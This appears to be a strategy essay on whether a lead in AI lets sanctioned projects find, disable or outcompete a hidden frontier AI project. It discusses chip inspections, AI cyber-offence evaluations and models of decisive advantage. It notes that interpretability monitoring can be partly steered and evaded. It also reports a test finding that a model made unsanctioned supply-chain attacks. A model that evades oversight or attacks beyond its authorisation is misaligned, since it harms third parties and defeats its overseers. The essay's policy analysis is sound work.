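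Small sites are a particular problem for limits on the size of training runs. A hundred H100s would take more than nine months to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for Scher and colleagues' prohibition. Ten such sites working together would take one month, and an inspector at any of them would see only a tenth of the run. Advances in training across multiple sites are one reason to track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, since chips have to come from a factory regardless of how many buildings their owner uses.

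### Inspecting the declared sites

A cheat could use licensed chips for forbidden work and describe the work as something else, so it might not need a secret building. Inspectors therefore have to check what the declared data centres are doing as well as look for undeclared ones. In a world with 200 million H100e, falsely labelling 0.25 percent of the licensed work would give a project as much computing power as 500,000 hidden chips.

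80,000 Hours reports that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. It estimates that monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hardware would take one or two years to get ready. Monitoring therefore seems plausible as an engineering project, but no pair of rival governments has yet relied on it.

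Inspectors could also interview developers, read the records of training runs and examine code. These methods work best where the company has to cooperate. At an unlisted site, inspectors would first have to get inside. An agreement could give them the right to visit suspect buildings at short notice, but a government hiding a project could delay them while it moved the chips.

### People who talk

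Every hidden project has staff, and any of them might tell someone. If each person independently has the same small chance of talking in a given year, then

chance that somebody talks = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

If a project has 500 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking per year (both numbers are invented), the chance that somebody talks is 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 50 people, the five-year figure falls to 22 percent. Better AI could therefore make a hidden project less likely to leak, as well as faster.

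In practice, a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and a report from one informant might not convince anybody, though spies could help confirm it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important. According to the article, AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely accessible but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise. An agency might have more intercepted messages and satellite images than ever but be less able to trust them.

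The article also describes a danger for spies. Researchers have tried to use AI to predict crime, and a counterintelligence service could use the same tools to predict where a foreign officer will meet an agent. The country with the hidden project would be working on its own territory, with its own cameras and records, so it might gain more from these tools than the agency trying to spy on it.

### What better AI adds to the search

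A more capable AI could compare millions of sales records with customs data and electricity bills to pick out buildings worth inspecting. It could also help engineers find weaknesses in monitoring devices before a cheat did. Both uses extend work that AI already does, but nobody has tested them against a state trying to hide a data centre.

Plan A predicts more than this by 2040, based on two technologies. The first is privacy-preserving verification, which would let an auditor confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules without seeing its customers' data. Engineers can already build parts of it. The second is reliable lie detectors, which would let officials prove to a rival government that they know of no hidden project. Today's polygraphs, which record signs such as pulse and sweating, are nowhere near reliable enough.

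Even a very good lie detector would produce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest people, a test of 10,000 officials would produce about 100 false alarms, which investigators would have to sort from any real ones. A government could also limit knowledge of the project to people whom the agreement did not allow foreigners to question. Confidence about 2040 therefore depends on governments agreeing to broad enough questioning, as well as on the invention of the lie detector.

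Auditors might prefer to question the AI systems that worked at a site. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cites research on reading a model's internal activity that Anthropic published in July 2026. According to the commenter, researchers could inspect less than a tenth of that activity, and the part they could inspect could be steered. A project that was hiding its work could exploit both weaknesses.

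None of this necessarily requires a lead over the hidden project's owner. Under Plan A, both countries have access to AI at the ceiling, so China could use it to plan how to hide the project while the United States used it to search. Better AI would favour the searchers only if it helped searching more than hiding, or if the agreement gave the searchers data that AI could analyse.

### Which lead predicts discovery

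A lead measured in months is almost useless for predicting how soon the authorities will find a hidden project. A project six months behind might occupy one enormous building or 500 ordinary ones and get the same benchmark score. Capability thresholds are slightly more useful. An AI that can do the work of hundreds of researchers lets a project employ fewer people who might talk, which probably makes the project harder to find.

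Computing power is the best guide of the three, but only if analysts count the hidden project's physical chips and ignore the efficiency of its algorithms. Missing chips show up in sales records and use electricity, whereas a project that improves its algorithms could double its effective compute without becoming any easier to detect.

The chance of finding a hidden project depends on its absolute size rather than its size relative to the larger project. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e faces the same 200-to-one disadvantage against 100 million as one with 5,000 faces against a million. The first would need the output of a power station if it used H100s, while the second could fit in a warehouse. Inspectors can better judge their chances by estimating how many chips the hidden project could have, how many buildings it could spread them over, and how many people would have to keep the secret.

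## Whether a lead lets the leader disable a hidden project

Once the authorities have found a hidden project, they have to reach it, do damage that lasts, and survive the owner's response. If the owner is a company working without its government's knowledge, the police can seize the chips without a capability lead. Disabling a project is harder when a government owns and protects it.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of three others:

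chance of disabling = chance of finding the site × chance of reaching it × chance that the damage lasts

Suppose these are 80, 50 and 50 percent. The numbers are invented, and each assumes that the previous step succeeded. The overall chance is then 20 percent. An AI that could break into any network would raise the second number to 100 percent, but the overall chance would rise only to 40 percent. The formula also leaves out the owner's response, which may determine whether the leader orders an attack.

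A lead in AI probably helps most with reaching the site, because an AI that is good at hacking might get in without a missile or soldier crossing a border. This step also has the most public evidence.

### What the cyber tests measured

AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which includes industrial control systems, in three of ten.

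These networks were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, faced no human defenders and few security tools, and was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. Their predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had taken five months to design and build. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*.

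Zero Energy had no defence team either. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than the researchers had intended, though without any login details (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That judgement is about the models' skill, and doesn't mean they would do at least as well against a network whose owners were fighting back.

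AISI also ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. That makes the results less relevant to ordinary criminals, who would have to get around the safeguards, but not to a government that could ask the developer for an unrestricted version.

OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, called Critical, on 1 September. It was the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

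- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

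Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On separate tasks that tested evasion, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, so Astra was better at breaking in but hardly better at evading defences. The two assessments are compatible, because even a well-protected browser is very different from a guarded military site.

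### From a test network to a prepared site

The owner of a hidden data centre expects an attack and can disconnect it from the outside world, as China does with its secure site in *AI 2027*. In AISI's tests the models started inside the network, and getting inside may be the hardest part of attacking an isolated site. Mathur says the next version of Zero Energy will include a start from outside the network.

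A project can be sabotaged even if it is disconnected from the internet. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in around 2009 and 2010. The plant had no internet connection, and the attackers had no advanced AI. But Iran soon replaced the machines, so the attack was not enough to stop the programme for long.

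Isolation also makes it harder to divide a project among many buildings, because every connection between them is a possible way in. The leader's skill at hacking could therefore push the owner to put the project in one building, where it would be harder to hack but easier to find and bomb.

A real attacker may not get repeated attempts. In AISI's first simulation, a model could continue after setting off an alert, and AISI could start again after a failure. At a guarded site, staff might disconnect the affected machines and close the gap the attacker used. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the test provides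 no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Even if the leader breaks into a hidden project's systems, it may not do lasting damage. An owner with good backups could reinstall the software and restart training from a saved copy of the model, which might delay the project by only days or weeks. Destroying the chips would set it back much further, because an agreement that controls new chips makes them hard to replace.

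The leader would not have to destroy every chip. If the project lost 95 percent of its chips, it would need 2.7 years of algorithmic progress to make up for the loss if efficiency tripled every year, or 1.3 years if efficiency grew tenfold a year. But a trained model would survive if the owner had kept a copy, so an attack would do much less good once the project had finished a dangerous model.

Missiles can destroy chips without help from AI. A more capable AI might help planners choose a target or avoid casualties, but a lead on AI benchmarks doesn't remove the main obstacles to a strike, which are the site's defences and the risk of war.

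### How long an attacker stays ahead

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed run. A lead of one model generation can therefore turn consistent failure against a particular target into near-certain success.

Such a lead may not last long. According to ENTER.CO, the NCSC estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI's estimate of the gap is similar. A hidden project could download one of these models and use it to look for weaknesses in its own network. Under Plan A, the project might not have to wait for one, because both governments have access to AI at the ceiling. A lead in cyber capability would last only if the leader kept improving its AI and kept the best version to itself.

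In that case, the follower would stay at a disadvantage. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a six-month lead would let an attacker's AI complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the defender's AI could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend, so the advantage might be larger.

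A defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's, because it can leave the attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. Haigh's advice to British organisations includes taking unnecessary services off the internet, retiring old systems that nobody can patch, and keeping tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A hidden data centre could follow it more easily than most companies, since it has no customers to serve and few staff.

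But the site still runs a lot of ordinary software, and an attacker may need only one flaw the defender missed. During Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common browser. So a small, isolated site could probably defend itself with much weaker AI than the attacker's, while a project spread over hundreds of connected buildings might need AI almost as good.

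Irregular and OpenAI report the flaws they find to the software's makers, who can then fix them for everyone, including the owner of a hidden project. A government that wanted to keep a way into the project would have to keep some flaws secret, leaving its own hospitals and power companies exposed to anyone else who found them. Fixing flaws reduces the harm a hidden project can do, but it can also make the project harder to disable.

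An AI might also attack the wrong target. In simulations published in September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems when it faced a very hard task. The two sets of tests involved different situations, so both results may be right. A government that released such a model against a foreign data centre would have to consider that it might also damage a third country's systems.

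### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a monopoly on a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, while the Soviet Union secretly worked on its own. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1948, the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The CIA was still giving those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. A plan based on the most probable date would have allowed nearly four years more than the United States had. The United States learned of the test from radioactive debris that one of its aircraft collected on 3 September, after the project had succeeded.

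The American nuclear monopoly did little to help the United States find Soviet laboratories or judge their progress. It also didn't prevent theft. Soviet spies inside the American project passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

For most of those years the United States also had few weapons. It had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters to targets spread across an enormous country. A four-year lead in technology did not immediately give it enough weapons to stop a determined rival.

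American leaders had other reasons for not attacking. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a podcast interview with Rodriguez that the leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. In April 1950, NSC-68, a policy paper for Truman, advised against preventive war. It predicted that an atomic attack would badly hurt the Soviet Union but not force it to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

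Two differences suggest that a leader in AI could use its advantage sooner than the United States could use its atomic monopoly. A cyberattack on a data centre might kill nobody, whereas an atomic attack would have killed huge numbers of people, so a government might be readier to order the cyberattack. Bombs also took years to manufacture in quantity, while a company that has trained an AI can run many copies of it almost immediately. But China or Russia could respond with nuclear weapons today, which the Soviet Union could not have done in 1948.

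The history is better evidence about governments' willingness to act than about their technical ability. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, which would be unusually long among today's AI companies, and still didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme.

### Why a nuclear-armed owner is hard to coerce

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a Carnegie scholar who used to direct technology policy at the White House National Security Council, argue in the same interview that nuclear weapons limit what even a very large AI lead can achieve. Their argument depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. While a country has this capability, a more advanced rival takes a terrible risk by threatening anything the country considers vital, such as its territory or its government's survival. Winter-Levy points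 out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but there are still real limits on what the United States can make Russia do.

Lalwani describes three ways to remove this protection. A leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications the rival would use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Each has to work almost perfectly. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one submarine could still end in catastrophe.

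A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each submarine, then

chance of destroying them all = (chance of destroying one)^(number of submarines)

With a 95 percent chance against each of 12 submarines, the attacker would destroy them all only 54 percent of the time. At 99 percent, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that at least one survived. (The numbers are invented, and a flaw common to every submarine would make the attacker's task easier.)

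AI could help find submarines and missile launchers by combining data from thousands of sensors. But seawater blocks radar, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. On land, a country can move its missile launchers at night or under cloud, cover roads with netting, and build decoys. Winter-Levy says many of these measures don't require technology as advanced as the attacker's. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would be sure enough to act even if officials said an AI was completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

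One reply is that AI could speed up military science faster than countries can adapt. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made what would otherwise be a century of progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, but the science of finding them would already be 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when the submarines retire.

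The example is an assumption, not a forecast, and a leader would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, where a rival might notice them. But Winter-Levy accepts that a country could become vulnerable if AI improved faster than its defences. The most worrying case may be an AI that gets more out of intelligence the leader already has, because the rival might see no sign of it. He expects even a leader with such an AI to take time to test it and change its military plans.

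The leader can disable a hidden data centre without eliminating anyone's nuclear weapons, as long as the owner would rather lose the site than start a nuclear war. It is often reasonable to expect this. A government that had secretly broken a treaty might keep quiet if a computing cluster stopped working for no clear reason, especially if it couldn't prove who was responsible, but it would find the bombing of the building much harder to ignore.

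Winter-Levy explains that the outcome of conflicts between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will accept more risk. If the owner sees the hidden project as its only protection against a rival with far better AI, it may treat an attack on the project as a threat to its own survival. A larger lead could then make the owner's response more dangerous, because it would have more to fear from losing.

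The hidden project's owner might also retaliate in a way that stops well short of nuclear war. It knows where the sanctioned data centres are because they are on a public or shared register, while the leader may have found only some of the hidden sites. If each side began destroying the other's chips, the sanctioned projects would have far more to lose.

### Sabotage without a lead

If a project is visible and fragile, its rivals may not need to be ahead to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival they see trying to dominate through AI, with methods that range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none tries to dominate. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War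 idea of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is plausible because breaking a large training project is much easier than building one. A country with no frontier AI company can still have missiles and good hackers. Under MAIM, both leaders and followers can therefore disable an AI project.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that such an arrangement would be stable. States would need to see each other's AI projects clearly and be able to damage them. Both are probably possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep terrorists from stealing the AI while still letting rival states watch and sabotage it. The institute considers the risk of war high because countries trying to slow each other down could easily escalate.

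The threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on works less well against a hidden project than against a giant data centre, because states can't threaten a building they don't know about. The owner of a giant data centre can't conceal it and has a great deal to lose, so the threat alone may keep such projects small, and states would then rarely have to carry it out. Governments could also agree in advance on what each would treat as a reason to attack. But mutual sabotage might encourage governments to hide their projects, because the visible ones would be the easiest to attack.

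MAIM undermines the assumption that a government can stop a hidden project only if its own sanctioned project is far ahead. If inspectors have found a conventional data centre and its owner is unlikely to retaliate, ordinary weapons may be enough to disable it. If the site is unknown, or its owner would risk nuclear war to defend it, another six months of lead may help very little.

### Which lead predicts success

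The length of a lead in months is a weak guide to whether the leader can disable a hidden project. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor had completely different results on Zero Energy, but a lead of the same length might make no difference on a network that both models could solve, or that neither could.

More effective compute helps somewhat, because the leader can run more attempts and let its AI work longer on each. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more computing power, up to the limit of the test. But successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, so even a small project could afford to test its own defences thousands of times. A leader with 200 times as many chips is unlikely to be 200 times better at breaking into one site.

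Capability thresholds are the best predictor of the three if the test resembles the target. An official would learn more from knowing whether an AI can get past an alert security team than from knowing that it is eight months ahead. No public test has shown that an AI can do this at an isolated site, so the Critical designation is not a sufficient reason to rely on AI to disable such a site.

The threshold would still cover only the technical part of the decision. An AI that could enter any connected network would be little use against a building with no network connections, though a 1990s missile might destroy it. Whether a government would fire the missile depends mostly on who owns the building and how they could retaliate.

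## Whether a lead lets the leader outcompete a hidden project

A leader that can't find a hidden project, or doesn't dare to attack it, may still be able to outcompete it with defences, an economy and armed forces so strong that the hidden AI can't change the outcome. This is the most demanding use of a lead, because the leader has to stay stronger for as long as the hidden project survives.

### Thirty years, divided by ten or a hundred

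In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), written seven years before Plan A, Kokotajlo estimated how long such a lead would have to be. He was answering people who expected AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and who thought many projects would share the progress, so none could get far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted the speed but thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a responsible project with that advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

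Kokotajlo began with military history. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. To compare whole countries, he borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He concluded that, several times in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

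If AI speeds up technology, a country or company can build the same advantage in less time:

lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

A tenfold speed-up reduces the lead needed to three years, and a hundredfold speed-up reduces it to 0.3 years, or just under four months.

A project still has to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies keeping their own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. The company with the most private discoveries would progress fastest, even if the rest of the world combined discovered more. Investors could cover its losses, as DeepMind's parent company had done for years. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo expected a single company to leak much less than a whole economy.

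In his example, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years of progress, not the 15 to 150 he gives. Five years is far short of the 30 that his historical argument requires.

### An army without its factories

One reader of the essay objected that 1939 Germany, sent back to 1910, would lose most of its ability to fight. The reader argued that it lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to conquer western Europe, and that 1910 industry could not have supplied fuel and steel in the quantity or quality its army needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, or reorganised its economy within a year or two, but then acknowledged that the reader might be right.

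The objection applies well to a hidden project. Its AI might design weapons decades ahead of anyone else's, but making them would take machines and materials that the project doesn't own. But the surrounding economy might be more useful to it than the economy of 1910 would have been to a German general. Under Plan A, the world in the mid-2030s has robot factories and enormous data centres, and a more advanced AI might be able to use them as they are.

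### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more basic mistake in his argument by confusing a lead measured in discoveries with one measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 a year and the lead shrinks to 0.3 years, or just under four months. The lead that the leader needs also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

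The result is different if each project speeds up through its own private work. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a three-year lead would still be three years long but would be worth much more. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

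Leaks could strengthen or weaken the leader's position. Kokotajlo had argued that spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because people and institutions would be much the same as before. If a spy takes a year to get a method out of a laboratory, and progress is ten times faster than it used to be, the method arrives out of date by what would once have been ten years of progress. When a reader of the review made a similar point, Kokotajlo agreed that this delay would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. His argument applies better to methods than to stolen model weights.

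After the review, he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. But he no longer believed that a leader could easily keep one. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably keep its lead. He also thought, with some hesitation, that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.

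Plan A has companies publish their research, which helps the hidden project too, while the sanctioned projects keep the benefit of their chips to themselves. To outcompete a hidden project under this plan, the sanctioned projects would need to get most of their advantage from what they build.

### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar claim about war between states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and imagines superintelligence compressing the twentieth century's military progress into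 less than a decade.

The two figures are consistent. A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the normal pace. A one-year lead would equal only ten, and the Gulf War is not evidence that ten years is enough.

Winning the war also took much more than technology. The coalition spent more than five months moving equipment and troops, including over half a million Americans, to the Gulf, and it fought with weapons that factories had been producing for years. A country that had only designed those weapons would not have won. The American atomic monopoly was limited in the same way in its first years, when the United States had very few bombs.

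Under a capability ceiling, Aschenbrenner's argument can also favour the hidden project. Plan A forecasts that sanctioned projects will build superintelligence in 2040 and that a hidden project will do so in about 2044. If the hidden project took half as long as forecast, it would get there around 2037, three years before the sanctioned projects.

### When an early lead compounds

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models how technology and industry affect each other. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that nothing the follower can do within a realistic time stops it from falling further behind. Such an advantage need not give the leader any power to coerce the follower.

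The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in three dimensions:

- **Technology:** how capable each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much work each side's AI does across the economy.
- **Hardware:** how much AI each side's chips, data centres and power stations can run.

Better technology makes AI worth using more widely. Wider use produces experience and data, which improve the technology. Better technology and wider use both raise the leader's income, and the leader spends part of it on more hardware. But the leader also runs out of new uses for AI, while the follower imitates the leader's technology and builds its own hardware.

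When hardware is plentiful, the gap in technology and deployment grows if

learning × uptake > imitation × saturation

In Sytsma's model, a lead compounds when learning times uptake is greater than imitation times saturation. Learning is how strongly a deployment gap widens the technology gap each year, and uptake is how strongly a technology gap widens the deployment gap. Imitation and saturation are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. In one example, learning is 0.2, uptake is 0.4, and both closing rates are 0.15. The first product is 0.08 and the second is 0.0225, so the lead compounds.

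When hardware is scarce, a leader can deploy only as much AI as its chips can run. The condition becomes

learning × reinvestment > imitation × (hardware catch-up − reinvestment)

Reinvestment is how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and hardware catch-up is the rate at which that gap would otherwise close. In the same example these are 0.05 and 0.15. The left side is now 0.01 and the right side 0.015, so the lead erodes. A shortage of chips has saved the follower. With much stronger learning and reinvestment the lead would compound despite the shortage, because the leader would be able to buy its way out and the follower would not. (Both conditions assume that investors move money quickly. In the model, slower investment mostly delays the result.)

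AI that improves AI can make a lead compound without either condition. The technology gap then widens by itself, faster than the follower can close it through imitation.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied how long the leader's initial advantage lasted and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend all of its income for ten years to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

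| Length of the initial advantage | Lead erodes (fast investment) | 100-fold gap (fast investment) | 100-fold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 58% |

An initial lead eight times as long raises the chance of a 100-fold gap by less than half under fast investment, and it barely affects whether the lead erodes. In the remaining runs, the gap grows so slowly that the leader is only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. In this model, the length of the initial lead therefore matters less than whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain it.

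A 100-fold gap also takes years to develop. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years when AI improves itself and 14.5 years when the lead grows only through deployment and investment. Some runs take as little as three years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the others, and learning from deployment produced two. But these proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The parameter that determines whether technology improves itself was drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes technology self-improving. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have started with self-improving technology, and nearly 80 percent of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the rest. The overall figure of roughly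 one half is thus a poor guide to the real odds, and someone who doubts that AI will improve itself at the necessary rate has reason to expect a much lower one.

The model is also limited because it assumes that AI can do all human work and that its owners can control it, and because it leaves out alliances, third countries and military power. Sytsma drew the values for learning and uptake from the range zero to one because there was no evidence to narrow it. He presents the results as a study of how competition could behave, not as a forecast.

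### A project with no customers

A hidden project would do badly on most of these measures. It can't sell its AI widely, so it learns little from deployment and earns little to reinvest. It also can't buy chips openly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in Plan A would roughly double every year despite the slowdown. At that rate, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, while the hidden project would have the same building and ageing chips.

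The gap in computing power grows even faster. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden project that began with one in 400 of the world's chips would have about one in four million by 2040.

To turn its intelligence into power, a hidden project would probably have to build things that others could see. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. AI and robots might shorten these times, but a project that built its own robots, then used them to build drones and more chips, would need land, electricity and materials on a scale that is hard to explain away. Inspectors would have another chance to find the project with each step it took towards matching the sanctioned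 economy.

This protection is weaker when a major government owns the project. Under Plan A, China would have its own licensed factories and data centres, so it could give the hidden AI's designs to engineers in an ordinary plant. Inspectors might wonder why Chinese technology had suddenly improved, but China could release the designs slowly and credit them to its sanctioned AI. A company or a terrorist group with the same hidden AI would find this much harder.

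Some dangerous uses of AI need almost no industry. An AI might design a pathogen for a small laboratory to produce, or attack computer networks over the internet. Kokotajlo's review describes a company that uses AI to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, without ever fighting it. Having a thousand times as much industry would not protect a leader from this unless its officials noticed.

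The leader's larger economy gives it more to spend on defence, but it has to deploy defences as well as invent them. Smartphones, which Sytsma uses as a guide to how quickly AI might spread, took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption. If hospitals installed protection against an AI-designed pathogen at that rate, a sanctioned project's three-year lead in designing the protection could run out before half of them had it.

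### Using the leader's own machines

One critic of Plan A fears that a smarter hidden AI might take over part of the leader's industry instead of building its own. On Davidson's figures, 1 percent of the world's compute in 2033 would be about 400 times what the hidden project started with.

Davidson's objection to Plan A is related, but its main target is governments and companies that already control licensed chips. Plan A stops improvements in AI software on the brink of an intelligence explosion while the number of chips keeps growing. He compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster:

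| Growth in compute | Speed-up of the explosion | An explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (2033) | 25 times | 15 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 625 times | 14 hours |

Under Plan A, companies publish even the new algorithms that regulators ban as too dangerous to run. This would add to the danger, because a cheat could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. Davidson thinks this would make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a rival's secret intelligence explosion would be tempted to start its own first.

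How much the dry tinder matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion were coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster would add little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

A hidden project in an unlisted building can't use the computing power in licensed data centres by itself. Its owner might, by developing the forbidden AI in secret and moving it into those data centres on the day the deal broke down. The secret development would be small enough to hide, and the work that needed enormous computing power might be finished before anyone could respond. Under the plan, China would have about 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040, so a Chinese project could use that compute instead of having to outgrow the sanctioned economy from its own building.

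### The threat to destroy the tinder

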